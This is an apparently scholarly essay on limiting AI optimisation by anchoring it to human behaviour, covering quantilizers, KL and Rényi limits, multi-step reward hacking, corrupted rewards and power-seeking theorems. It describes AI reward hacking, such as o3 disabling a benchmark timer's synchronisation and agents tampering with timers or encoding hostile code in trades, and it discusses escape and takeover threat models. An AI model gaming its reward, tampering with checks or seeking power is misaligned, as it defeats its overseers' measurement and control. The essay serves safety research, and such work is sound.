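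Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best one scored only 1.9 above the average text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. By the earlier rule, an agent with a KL penalty would gain from using the sequence only if β was below about 0.0014.

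Newer results are mostly consistent with this. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem, using the more recent reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) likewise models the scores for each prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions and reports evidence that this is reasonable.

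Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong, however. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of 30,000 texts from each of four language models. The raw scores appeared to have very heavy tails only because the scale stops at 1, and the tails looked light after a transformation removed that limit. A pilot with 2,000 texts had also shown a large difference in tail shape between two conditions, but the difference was only about a thirtieth as large in the full sample. Zhou notes that the scores Kwa and colleagues used had no upper limit, so the artefact does not affect their conclusion.

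A more basic problem for safety is that sampling can easily miss rare behaviours. A sample of 16,000 texts has less than a 2% chance of containing a given behaviour whose base probability is one in a million, but an agent with 1 nat of KL divergence could show that behaviour 9.5% of the time. A normal curve fitted to the top few hundred scores is weak evidence of whether such behaviour exists or how the reward model would rate it.

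A reward model with well-behaved scores on ordinary text can still give extreme scores to text that an optimiser finds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a small model, under a KL penalty, to attack a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with strings of tokens that need not mean anything. The rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. This was the distribution after training, whereas the theorem concerns the base policy, so the result does not show that the theorem's condition held.

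All of these studies measured scores for text, and the rewards of agents that act in the world could be quite different. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, so a trading agent's profits would be too. A reward for making a program faster has a similar problem if it is the old running time divided by the new one. When o3 disabled the synchronisation that METR's timer relied on, the measured time fell to almost nothing, which leaves such a ratio with practically no upper limit.

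### Bounding the reward

The most direct remedy is to cap the proxy reward. If every reward lies between 0 and B, a policy within a small KL divergence of the imitator can raise the average reward by at most B × √(KL/2). At 0.01 nats, that is about 7% of B.

A bounded reward combined with a KL penalty also gives something like the quantilizer's guarantee. The agent multiplies an action's base probability by exp(U/β)/Z, which is at most exp(B/β). In the coding example, capping the proxy at 2 cuts tampering at β = 1 from 40.9% to 0.02% and raises expected true utility from 0.73 to 1.23. The protection is weaker with a hard KL budget, because a large budget lets β fall close to zero, which makes exp(B/β) very large.

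The cap has to apply to each outcome separately. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average reward instead backfires. An agent with a heavy-tailed proxy can then get almost the whole capped value with almost no divergence, so nearly every policy that scores well is useless.

The main drawback of clipping is that it discards information about outcomes beyond the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Clipping works better when extreme scores carry little information, and researchers have long clipped score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. Choosing the cap also requires the advance knowledge of honest scores mentioned earlier.

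### Stricter limits on probability ratios

The other approach leaves the reward alone and changes the divergence. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α:

D_α(agent ‖ base) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ agent(a) × [agent(a)/base(a)]^(α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. A quantilizer has the same divergence, log(1/q), at every order, so it was a fair starting point for comparing the limits.

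A divergence limit of higher order tolerates heavier tails. Under a chi-squared limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the gain in proxy utility by the proxy's standard deviation times √χ². The theorem on correlated proxies uses the same step. In the power-law example, a chi-squared limit of 1.72 allows a gain of at most 1.1, whereas the gain is unbounded under any KL limit. But if the chance of exceeding t fell only as 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite and the chi-squared limit would not bound the gain either. A limit of order α requires the average of |U|^(α/(α−1)) to be finite, and a hard cap on ratios requires only a finite mean. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues guarantees a finite gain for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), with θ above zero, but does not cover power laws.

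The order also determines the shape of the best policy. Under KL, the agent weights actions by exp(U/β). Under a Rényi limit, it gives zero weight to actions with utility below a threshold t and weights the others by (U − t)^(1/(α−1)). Above the threshold, this weight is linear in U for chi-squared and nearly constant for very large α, which makes the agent a quantilizer. The next table applies the KL, chi-squared and quantilizer rules to the coding example, with limits set so that each agent is about 2.3 nats of KL from the base policy.

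| Limit | Weight given to high scores | Tampering | Most tampering possible at any score | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 2.3 nats | Exponential | 31% | 32% | 0.84 |
| Chi-squared of 9.6 | Linear | 0.9% | 3.1% | 1.98 |
| No ratio above 10 | Flat | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.00 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They raised the proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which makes the tails heavier without changing the ranking of any two answers. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and mostly levelled off. The attack with meaningless tokens gave a similar contrast. The higher orders did better, but the comparison used the same β throughout, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is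 never smaller than KL, so some of the improvement may come from a tighter anchor. A quantilizer would have behaved identically at every power, since it uses only the ranking. Laidlaw and colleagues used unaltered rewards, and the advantage of chi-squared over KL was less clear in their results.

Stricter limits also restrict good rare actions. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares exponential and linear weighting for choosing among a language model's answers, which are scored between 0 and 1. When very few answers score near the top, which the paper calls a light tail, linear weighting tends to miss the outstanding ones, while exponential weighting finds them. When many answers score near the top, exponential weighting is more likely to pick one that the reward model has overrated. The paper's method estimates the tail for each prompt and adjusts the weighting to match. It did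 better than fixed rules across a range of models and tasks, but it has the difficulty Zhou describes, because it must estimate the tail's shape from a limited number of scores.

A hard cap on how much an agent can raise any action's probability sacrifices the most, because it also limits rare good actions. If one engineer in a million would think of a brilliant solution, the quantilizer with q = 0.37 can find it in only 2.7 of a million attempts, while an agent with the same KL divergence could find it in nearly one attempt in ten. A divergence depends only on probabilities, so it cannot separate that engineer from an equally rare one who would sabotage the timer. Designers who want the rare solution have to rely on the proxy to distinguish the two.

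## Whether small departures add up over many actions

A cap on probability ratios gives firm protection for one draw from the base policy. But an agent that maintains software or trades shares makes thousands of choices, and each one affects what it faces next. Designers can apply the cap to each choice separately or to the whole sequence, and the two options give enormously different levels of protection.

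### Two games and a trading agent

Taylor showed the difference with a pair of simple games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its proxy utility. The base policy names numbers uniformly at random. A 0.125-quantilizer that handles each game separately picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. A 0.125-quantilizer that treats the two games as one decision picks from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

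Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers exceed 0.875. Under the base policy, this happens one time in 64. It always happens with the agent that quantilizes each game separately, which multiplies the expected harm by 64. With the agent that quantilizes pairs, it happens one time in eight, which multiplies the expected harm by 8, the largest factor that any pattern of harm can produce for this agent.

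Quantilizing separately gives a higher average total, 1.875 against 1.667 for pairs. But an agent that picked from the best 64th of all pairs would average about 1.88, so the higher score comes almost entirely from the looser limit. The factor by which a course of action can become more likely grows exponentially with the number of choices. A 0.99-quantilizer drops only the worst 1% of the base policy's behaviour at each step, yet over 1,000 steps it can make a particular course of action 23,000 times as likely.

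Taylor's other example is an agent that buys or sells one Google share every minute, where the base policy picks between the two with equal probability. Another computer happens to add a 1 to a file whenever the agent sells and a 0 whenever it buys, and runs the file as a program after a million entries. If the agent chooses its trades so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI, the computer will run that AI. The agent has at most doubled the probability of any single trade, but has made the whole sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely. A cap of two doesn't restrict the agent here, because it lets the agent choose either of two equally likely options with certainty.

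Taylor did not expect an agent that quantilizes each trade independently to do this. The danger comes from an agent that ranks today's possible trades by their long-term effects.

Much smaller departures can also add up, without any hidden code. Suppose the agent may raise the probability of a trade by at most 1%, so it can sell 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. Over a million minutes, it sells about 10,000 more shares than it buys. The base policy's surplus is usually within 2,000 of zero and would reach 10,000 in about one in 10²³ runs, while the agent's reaches 10,000 in half of its runs.

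Software agents face a more ordinary version of the problem. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Either step is harmless alone, but together they can leak the credentials. *TRACE* (2026) adds that when agents make dozens to hundreds of tool calls, the consequences may surface only many steps later. An anchor can catch some of these cases if the base policy's probabilities depend on the history. People who have just opened a file of passwords rarely email its contents to a stranger, so the base policy would give that email a low probability. This does not help with the trades, because each one remains a 50-50 choice whatever came before it.

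### What a lifetime limit leaves

Designers could limit the total departure over the whole course of action. Suppose they allow a sequence of 1,000 actions to be up to 100 times as likely from the agent as from humans, and divide that allowance evenly. The probability of each action may then rise by a factor of at most 100^(1/1000), or about 1.0046, an increase of less than half a percent. If humans take an action 10% of the time, the agent may take it up to about 10.05% of the time.

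The table shows how this affects performance when each action's proxy utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy and the actions do not affect each other.

| Rule for 1,000 actions | Expected total score | Largest factor for a whole course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the base policy | 500 | 1 |
| Keep the best 99.54% at each action | 502 | 100 |
| Keep the best 1% of whole plans | 524 | 100 |
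| Keep the best 1% at each action | 995 | 10^2000 |

If designers limit how far each action departs from human behaviour, they get a very capable agent with almost no guarantee about its overall conduct. If they limit the total departure, the agent barely improves on humans, and its improvement per action shrinks as it works longer. The agent that quantilizes whole plans improves by 0.024 per action over 1,000 actions, but by only 0.0024 per action over 100,000.

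KL budgets lead to the same dilemma. Cohen and colleagues note that, for a model that acts step by step, the lifetime KL divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A limit of 0.01 nats per action therefore permits 10 nats over 1,000 actions and 1,000 nats over 100,000. Their experiment with longer conversations also led them to favour tracking the total. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves an upper bound on the total variation distance between whole trajectories, which is based on the expected distance between action choices and also grows with the number of steps. Since total variation never exceeds one, a limit of 0.001 per action guarantees nothing after 1,000 actions.

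The dilemma is milder when a few decisions matter far more than the rest. The agent can then use its allowed departures on those decisions and copy humans on the others. The Qwen Pilot Team's results on mathematics problems suggest that some tasks are like this.

Quantilizing whole plans is also less cumbersome if the agent chooses each plan piece by piece. The AI Alignment Forum post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes doing this, with each piece conditional on the earlier ones. In the two games, an agent that starts with 0.6 must follow it with at least 0.9, while one that starts with 0.9 can follow it with 0.6 or more. The result obeys the limit on pairs, whatever the pattern of harm.

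Those conditional probabilities depend on how well every possible continuation would score, so computing them is trivial for two numbers but very difficult for a project that lasts several days. The method also keeps the total limit, so at best it achieves the 524 in the table.

### Harms that simply add up

A limit on each action is enough if the total harm is the sum of separate harms, one for each action. Each harm then rises by at most a factor of 1/q, so the total does too. Suppose that in the two games, every number above 0.875 causes one unit of damage by itself. The base policy then causes 0.25 units on average and the agent that quantilizes separately causes 2, an increase by a factor of 8 instead of 64.

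The assumption is reasonable for many unrelated jobs. If the coding agent is a 0.1-quantilizer and speeds up 1,000 programs for 1,000 customers, it tampers with one timer on average, compared with 0.1 for the human demonstrators. That is the same tenfold increase as for a single job.

But suppose all the programs belong to one system, which can survive one faulty program but not two. The demonstrators would break it about 0.5% of the time and the agent about 26% of the time, more than fifty times as often. If the system could survive two faults but not three, the agent would break it about five hundred times as often as the demonstrators. The additive assumption fails whenever harm depends on a combination of actions, and the error grows with the number of actions in the combination.

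Taylor considered the assumption dangerous for this reason, although she thought quantilizing choices independently was usually safe. She asked whether an intermediate condition could allow independent quantilizing while still ruling out the agent that spells out a program. One candidate is to remove the agent's motive for coordinating its actions.

*MONA*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, takes this approach without using an anchor. It defines multi-step reward hacking as a strategy that needs at least two steps to get the high return, with no single step being enough. The training method rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, but never for what happens later. An agent trained this way gains nothing by preparing a hack for a later step.

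In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

If designers combined this training with a cap on each action, the trading agent would have no incentive to spell out a program. The combination would still not prevent harms that build up without a plan, such as the surplus of 10,000 sales. The Google DeepMind researchers also acknowledge that a model may pursue a multi-step hack for reasons other than its reward. The agent will also not learn excellent strategies that the overseer cannot understand, because the overseer must see the point of each step in advance.

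### Limiting the time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to Markov decision processes, which are models where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Her version assumes that hidden harm comes from being in particular states, and that it accumulates with the time the agent spends there. Let R(s) be the proxy reward for state s and P(s) the hidden penalty, which is never negative. A policy is quantilal if it maximises

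the minimum over P of E_agent[R − ηP], where E_base[P] ≤ 1

The averages are over time, usually with less weight on later moments. The parameter η is the designers' estimate of how much hidden harm the base policy causes.

This is the same game against an adversary as in ordinary quantilizing, but with states in place of actions. The adversary puts the whole penalty on the state where the agent has increased its share of time by the largest factor, so the agent maximises

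E_agent[R] − η × max over s of [agent(s)/base(s)]

where agent(s) and base(s) are the two policies' shares of time in state s. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same kind of comparison in their occupancy anchor, but with the chi-squared divergence in place of the largest ratio.

Suppose a maintenance robot earns 1 per hour in an office and 2 per hour in a server room, where human staff spend 1% of their time. Moving to the server room permanently would multiply its time there by 100, which is worthwhile if η is below 0.01. If η is higher, the guaranteed value is greatest when the robot divides its time as the staff do. A limit on each movement could fail to prevent the problem, as it could with the car parked on the on-ramp.

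Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that an algorithm can find a quantilal policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. She had earlier proved that approximate solutions can be found in polynomial time. The algorithm solves a linear program whose unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time spent on each action in each state. The constraints require the shares to be consistent with how states follow one another, and one further constraint for each state covers an adversary who puts the whole penalty on that state.

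With the usual geometric discounting, the policy needs no memory of the past, though it may have to randomise. Quantilizing over a long period is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

However, the input includes a list of every state. If 100 independent yes-or-no facts describe the agent's surroundings, there are about 10³⁰ states. The algorithm also requires the probability that each action will lead to each state. Kosoy left for future work the case where the agent must learn these probabilities.

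In the trading example, the limit's effect depends on what counts as a state. If the state records only the latest trade, an agent that spells out a program with equal numbers of 0s and 1s spends half its time in each state, exactly as the base policy does, so the limit does nothing. If the state includes the whole file, the base policy almost never reaches the harmful state, so the limit blocks the plan. But there are then more than 2^1,000,000 states, too many for any computer to list. Recording the running surplus of sales instead would keep the number of states manageable and catch the 10,000 surplus sales, but designers would have to know in advance that the surplus mattered.

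### Picking one good state at random

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands there. They prove that without any assumption about which rewards are wrong, no agent can reliably do well. The robot cannot tell whether the reading in the shower is false or the readings everywhere else are.

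Their positive result assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that at most *m* of the *N* states have corrupted rewards. It also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, can stay in any state, and has plenty of good states to choose from. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there permanently.

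The proof is short. By assumption, at least (1 − δ)N states have a high enough reward. At most *m* of the candidates are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/[(1 − δ)N]. In the worst case, a corrupt state is worth nothing and the others are worth δ. Choosing δ = 1 − √(m/N) gives the best guarantee, which is an average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, of at most

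1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. That limit rises to 0.19 if 1% are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

This agent avoids the problem of repeated choices by making one random choice that settles the rest of its life. However, it is not imitation-anchored, because its base distribution treats all states equally and involves no human behaviour. The guarantee also counts a corrupt state only as lost reward, not as a disaster. At 0.1% corruption, the agent may still have a 3% chance of spending its whole life in a corrupt state.

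Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and softmax is a version that chooses actions at random, weighted by their estimated values. The last column gives the average from picking uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

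| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer beat both ordinary learners in every case, although its results varied greatly from run to run. But with one goal tile, it did much worse than a fair draw at the two higher thresholds. All three thresholds keep the same tiles, so the differences presumably come from how the agent explored and learned. The theorem does not cover this grid, because most tiles have a low reward.

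In most tasks, an agent cannot earn a high reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider agents that choose among whole policies. Picking at random from the high-scoring policies would not work, because many of them may lead to the same corrupt state. Their general agent instead groups policies by the states that supply their reward and favours policies that collect reward from many different states. The guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards, and Everitt and colleagues say the procedure is unsuitable for practical use.

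### An agent that works for days

A software agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds for three days makes about 26,000 calls. If a total limit of a factor of 100 were shared equally among them, each call's probability could rise by only 0.018%. To quantilize the whole job instead, designers would need a base policy for complete three-day projects. They would also need a way to score projects before the agent acts, because it cannot carry out a hundred of them on the live system and then keep a good one.

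The other approaches do not fit this agent well either. Its harms do not simply add up, because the harm from one action can depend on an earlier one. If the agent writes a password to a log on Monday, sharing the log on Wednesday may leak the password. Kosoy's method could handle this only if the state recorded where every copy of the password was. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can visit every state and return, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a database cannot go back.

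Designers can make the additive assumption more accurate by, for example, dividing the project into 100 short tasks, giving each one a fresh copy of the software and no shared notes, and checking the results before combining them. If the agent quantilizes each task as a whole with q = 0.1, and the tasks cannot affect one another, the expected harm is at most ten times what the base policy would cause on the same tasks. If the tasks can interact, the worst-case factor is 10¹⁰⁰. The separation therefore has to be thorough, and the agent loses much of the memory and continuity that make a long-running agent useful.

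## Whether human-like behaviour is safe enough and useful enough

The guarantees discussed so far compare an agent with its base policy. If people would cause a lot of harm, limiting the agent to ten times as much does not make it safe. And if hardly anyone could succeed at a task, an agent that must act like a human will probably fail at it too. So even an agent anchored to a perfect copy of human behaviour may be too harmful or too limited to be worth building.

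### Ordinary acts with very large effects

Taylor worried that most ordinary human acts may turn out either very good or very bad because of butterfly effects, in which a small change has large, unpredictable consequences. Leaving for work a minute late changes which cars meet at a junction, and perhaps eventually who is born. The good and bad effects may cancel on average. But Taylor's guarantee covers only the harms, and a quantilizer could keep most of the harm while losing the benefit that offset it.

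Suppose half of all acts eventually do 1,000 units of good, the other half do 1,000 units of harm, and the task itself is worth 1 unit. The base policy's expected cost, counting only harms, is 500. The guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer is then an expected cost of at most 5,000, which is useless because no act does more than 1,000 units of harm. What actually happens depends on whether the proxy score has anything to do with the distant effects. If it does not, the top-scoring tenth of acts still contains as many good ones as bad ones, and the effects still cancel. But if 51% of the acts in that top tenth are harmful, the average loss is 20 units, or twenty times what the task is worth. (Carey's theorem, that only exact imitation has a guarantee when hidden effects have no limit, covers the worst case.)

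There is no obvious reason to expect such a relationship for a coding agent scored on this afternoon's running time. Taylor was thinking of a superintelligence that can predict which acts will turn out well. If its proxy is a company's profit in ten years, it could rank two equally polite emails by their distant effects on that profit, regardless of what else those effects did to the world. People write emails like these all the time, so neither has a low base probability, and an anchor would hardly restrict the choice.

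Taylor left open whether designers could interfere with butterfly effects, perhaps by having the agent plan as though an astronomically unlikely physical event would cancel them. A simpler precaution is to score plans only on their near-term results, so that the agent has no reason to exploit distant ones. This would make a 51% share of harmful acts much less likely, but it would not restore the formal guarantee.

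### How much wrongdoing an anchor can multiply

Any large record of human behaviour contains fraud, sabotage and violence. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of such an act by at most 1/q, so whether the result is acceptable depends on how rare the act is in the record, how bad it is and how often the agent acts.

Suppose designers will accept a total risk R of some disaster over N separate jobs. The base policy's chance of causing it in a single job must then be no more than about

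R × q / N

With a total risk of 1%, q = 0.01 and a million jobs, that rate is one disaster in ten billion jobs. Confirming it from records alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 billion jobs without a disaster. Designers would need some other reason to believe the rate is that low, for instance that no single worker has the means to cause the disaster.

Lesser harms are easier to accept. If human staff would steal the card numbers of 100 customers in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer might steal those of up to 1,000. That is bad, but the company would notice and could remove the thieves' actions from the record of staff behaviour.

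The full multiplication applies only to harmful acts that score well. Selection tends to keep profitable crimes and remove careless mistakes, which usually lower the score. Suppose one trader in 100 makes a blunder that does 1 unit of harm, and one in 1,000 commits a lucrative fraud that does 10 units. The traders' average harm is 0.02 units. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks plans by profit makes no blunders but commits fraud 1% of the time. Its average harm is 0.1 units, five times the traders' average, and all of it comes from deliberate wrongdoing.

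The record can also lead designers to underestimate how bad an act would be if an AI did it. Human wrongdoers are slow, get tired and have colleagues who may report them. A fast agent with wide access might do far more damage by making the same choice, so designers have to estimate the base policy's expected harm in the agent's circumstances rather than the employee's.

Some researchers doubt that even unmodified imitation is safe. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a forum post, argues that a flexible model trained on human decisions will learn an approximation of the planning behind them, and that this approximation may be dangerously wrong. For example, a person might plan only a few weeks ahead, while the model learns the same kind of planning without the time limit. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced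 imitator could threaten human extinction, and conclude that it probably would not. Most of these arguments involve a scenario about a subroutine inside the imitator.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns an imitator acting alone, so it is compatible with the objection to learned base policies that both of them made with other colleagues. An imitator that gives a takeover plan a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never carry it out, but an optimiser anchored to that imitator might.

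### Power-seeking under many decision rules

Another argument is that choosing less greedily does not remove the main danger, because most goals are easier to reach with power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this for a wide range of decision rules. They use "power" to mean, roughly, a position from which an agent could achieve many different goals.

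They illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can either die at once or survive and then reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome requires survival. In general, if the options that need power contain n copies of the options that do not, then for any utility function, at least n times as many of its reshuffled versions lead the agent towards power as away from it.

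The proof relies on the agent's decision rule being retargetable, meaning that when someone swaps the utilities of two outcomes, the agent's choice moves with them. The agent does not have to maximise utility. Utility minimisers, satisficers and agents that take the best of several random draws are all retargetable. The theorem also covers agents that choose outcomes with probability proportional to exp(U/β), which is the rule for an agent with a KL penalty and a uniform base policy.

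The list also includes quantilizers, but the proof for them assumes that the base distribution is uniform over every outcome the agent could bring about. Human behaviour is nothing like that. Even random behaviour is different, because acting at random rarely leads to power, while reaching a randomly chosen outcome often requires it. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination, which takes a working car and a competent driver.

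A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose an agent can finish its job in one ordinary way, or seize control of the company's servers and then bring about any of nine other outcomes. Assign ten different utilities to the ten outcomes at random. With a uniform base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer picks the single best outcome, so it seizes control under nine assignments in ten. Now suppose the base distribution matches human behaviour, and people would bring about each of the nine outcomes only once in 10,000 times, or 0.09% of the time in all. The same quantilizer then seizes control at most 0.9% of the time, under every assignment. In general, a q-quantilizer seeks power less than half the time, whatever its goal, if the base policy seeks power less than q/2 of the time.

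So the defenders' reply works for quantilizers with a human base policy. It is weaker for a KL penalty, because a high enough score can still outweigh a low base probability.

Turner has conjectured that the tendency returns if the base distribution gives enough probability to power-seeking. His more practical objection is that designers want results, so they will probably rerun the agent until it does something interesting. The risk then depends on the base policy's interesting plans, which may be safe much less often than its plans as a whole.

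Suppose 1% of human plans for a hard task achieve anything, and one in 20 of those works by acquiring power. Only one plan in 2,000 then involves seeking power, so a 0.1-quantilizer will rarely choose one. But nine in ten of the plans it chooses will be useless. If the designers discard those, 5% of the plans they keep will involve seeking power, the same proportion as if they had set q = 0.01. The proportion could be much higher for tasks that are nearly impossible without power.

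The theorem also has limits that apply to every agent it covers. It counts reshuffled utility functions, but people do not choose goals by reshuffling. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build a misaligned, power-seeking AI. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems can support claims about existential risk.

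### What a human-like agent cannot reach

The most common complaint about usefulness is that an anchor stops working once someone wants an AI to do what no human could. A person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. On this view, judgements about results extend further beyond past experience than patterns of behaviour do. Defenders answer that if past cases are enough to predict what people would reward in a new situation, they may also be enough to predict normal behaviour there. That seems doubtful for chess, where the rules determine who has won however strange the moves were.

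Anchoring puts a calculable limit on how often an agent can succeed. If the base policy succeeds with probability s, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q. With a KL budget of B nats for the whole task, an agent can succeed every time if s is at least e^(−B), and half the time if s is at least about e^(−2B)/4.

| Limit for the whole task | Rarest success it can achieve every time | Rarest success it can achieve half the time |
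|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| q = 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| KL budget of 20 nats | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁷ |

The KL rows look generous, but the same figures apply to any disaster that scores as well as the success.

Long tasks are harder than the table may suggest. Suppose winning a chess game takes 40 consecutive moves, each of which a strong player would find one time in ten. The base probability of the whole sequence is then 1 in 10⁴⁰, and an agent needs 92 nats to play it reliably. A ten-nat budget covers about four of the moves. Much superhuman skill may be of this kind, where people can get any single step right but nobody gets them all right.

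Choosing among human-like plans is still quite useful. If the quality of people's plans follows a normal distribution and the proxy measures it well, the average plan in the best tenth is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The average is 2.7 above in the best hundredth and 3.4 above in the best thousandth. An organisation would do very well if all its plans were as good as the best in a thousand. Selecting from the best millionth instead adds only another 1.6 standard deviations, while making the limit on harm a thousand times looser. Stronger selection would gain more in fields where a few people are vastly better than the rest.

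Designers can also change who the demonstrators are. A fix that one member of the public in a million would find might occur to one compiler engineer in 50. A 0.01-quantilizer anchored to compiler engineers could then find it every time. This seems to me better than lowering q, as long as the experts are no more likely than other people to do something terrible. It doesn't help with problems that the experts can't solve either.

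One critic argued that a quantilizer is nearly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, or about ten bits for q = 0.001. He therefore dismissed the design as no better than old proposals to restrict an AI's inputs and outputs. He may be right about capability, but he leaves out that a quantilizer uses those bits to choose among plans that people might have made.

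Imitations can also be fast and numerous. A million copies of one person, each running a hundred times faster than life, would do 100 million years of work in a year. But after ten years each copy would have a thousand years of experience, which no human has had, so it is unclear what a faithful imitation would be. Giving the copies short tasks avoids this problem but loses whatever depends on long study. Researchers also disagree about whether an imitator could reproduce the way people develop new scientific ideas over months, or only the ideas and habits they already had. More copies also do more jobs, so the base policy must cause fewer disasters per job to keep the total risk the same.

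Cohen and colleagues concede much of the complaint and claim only to offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The figures above make such performance plausible for tasks that skilled people sometimes do well, but much less plausible for a task that needs hundreds of unusual choices in a row.

### Agents that aim for a target

Jobst Heitzig's group would replace the design altogether. They think an AI should not maximise any function of the state of the world, and they study agents that try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a set target, or fall within a target range. They call the target an aspiration. Unlike a satisficer, which may still maximise, an aspiration-based agent must avoid overshooting the target as well as falling short of it.

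In one of their examples, an agent shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives in time on only two-thirds of trips. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose the target is an average of four. The agent could walk and buy six apples a third of the time and three otherwise, or it could take public transport and always buy six. Both plans average four apples, but the second leaves it with nothing a third of the time. Since many plans meet the target, the agent can choose among them on other grounds, such as predictability or how little they change the world.

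The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could get from each state. At every step it picks one action that can meet or undershoot the target and another that can meet or overshoot it. It then chooses between them at random with the right odds, and adjusts the target to fit what happened. The group proves that the expected total equals the original target if that target was achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. The method avoids having to compare whole plans one by one, the step that makes quantilizing over long tasks so difficult.

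As the group points out, an agent can hit its target on average and still be unsafe. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Conflicts with people can also remain when the target is modest. An agent that has a target of only a few trillion paperclips may still treat humanity as a threat to its plan. Heitzig replies that such a system should refuse tasks that interfere with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems.

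Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers any agent whose choices depend only on expected utility, which would include one that picked at random among plans that hit a target. It does not cover an agent that also chooses by safety criteria, and Heitzig's group is working on criteria that measure how much power an agent holds at each step. Such criteria may catch dangers that human records do not reveal, but they give no protection against a harm that none of them measures. A quantilizer, by contrast, limits any harm that people rarely cause. The two ideas could be combined in an agent that chooses among human-like plans that meet a target, though the target would have to be one that people sometimes reach.

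### Protection against unanchored agents

One developer's restraint does not stop another from building an unrestrained agent. Taylor asked how an organisation with a superintelligent but conservative AI could use it to reduce existential risk drastically, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects, and what abilities that would take. She did not answer, and the answer probably depends on the kind of defence needed.

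The anchored agent is at a disadvantage in a direct contest of planning. On the normal curve used above, a rival that takes the best of a billion plans gets a plan about 6 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.7 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The rival's proxy may be badly flawed, but everyone else bears much of the resulting harm.

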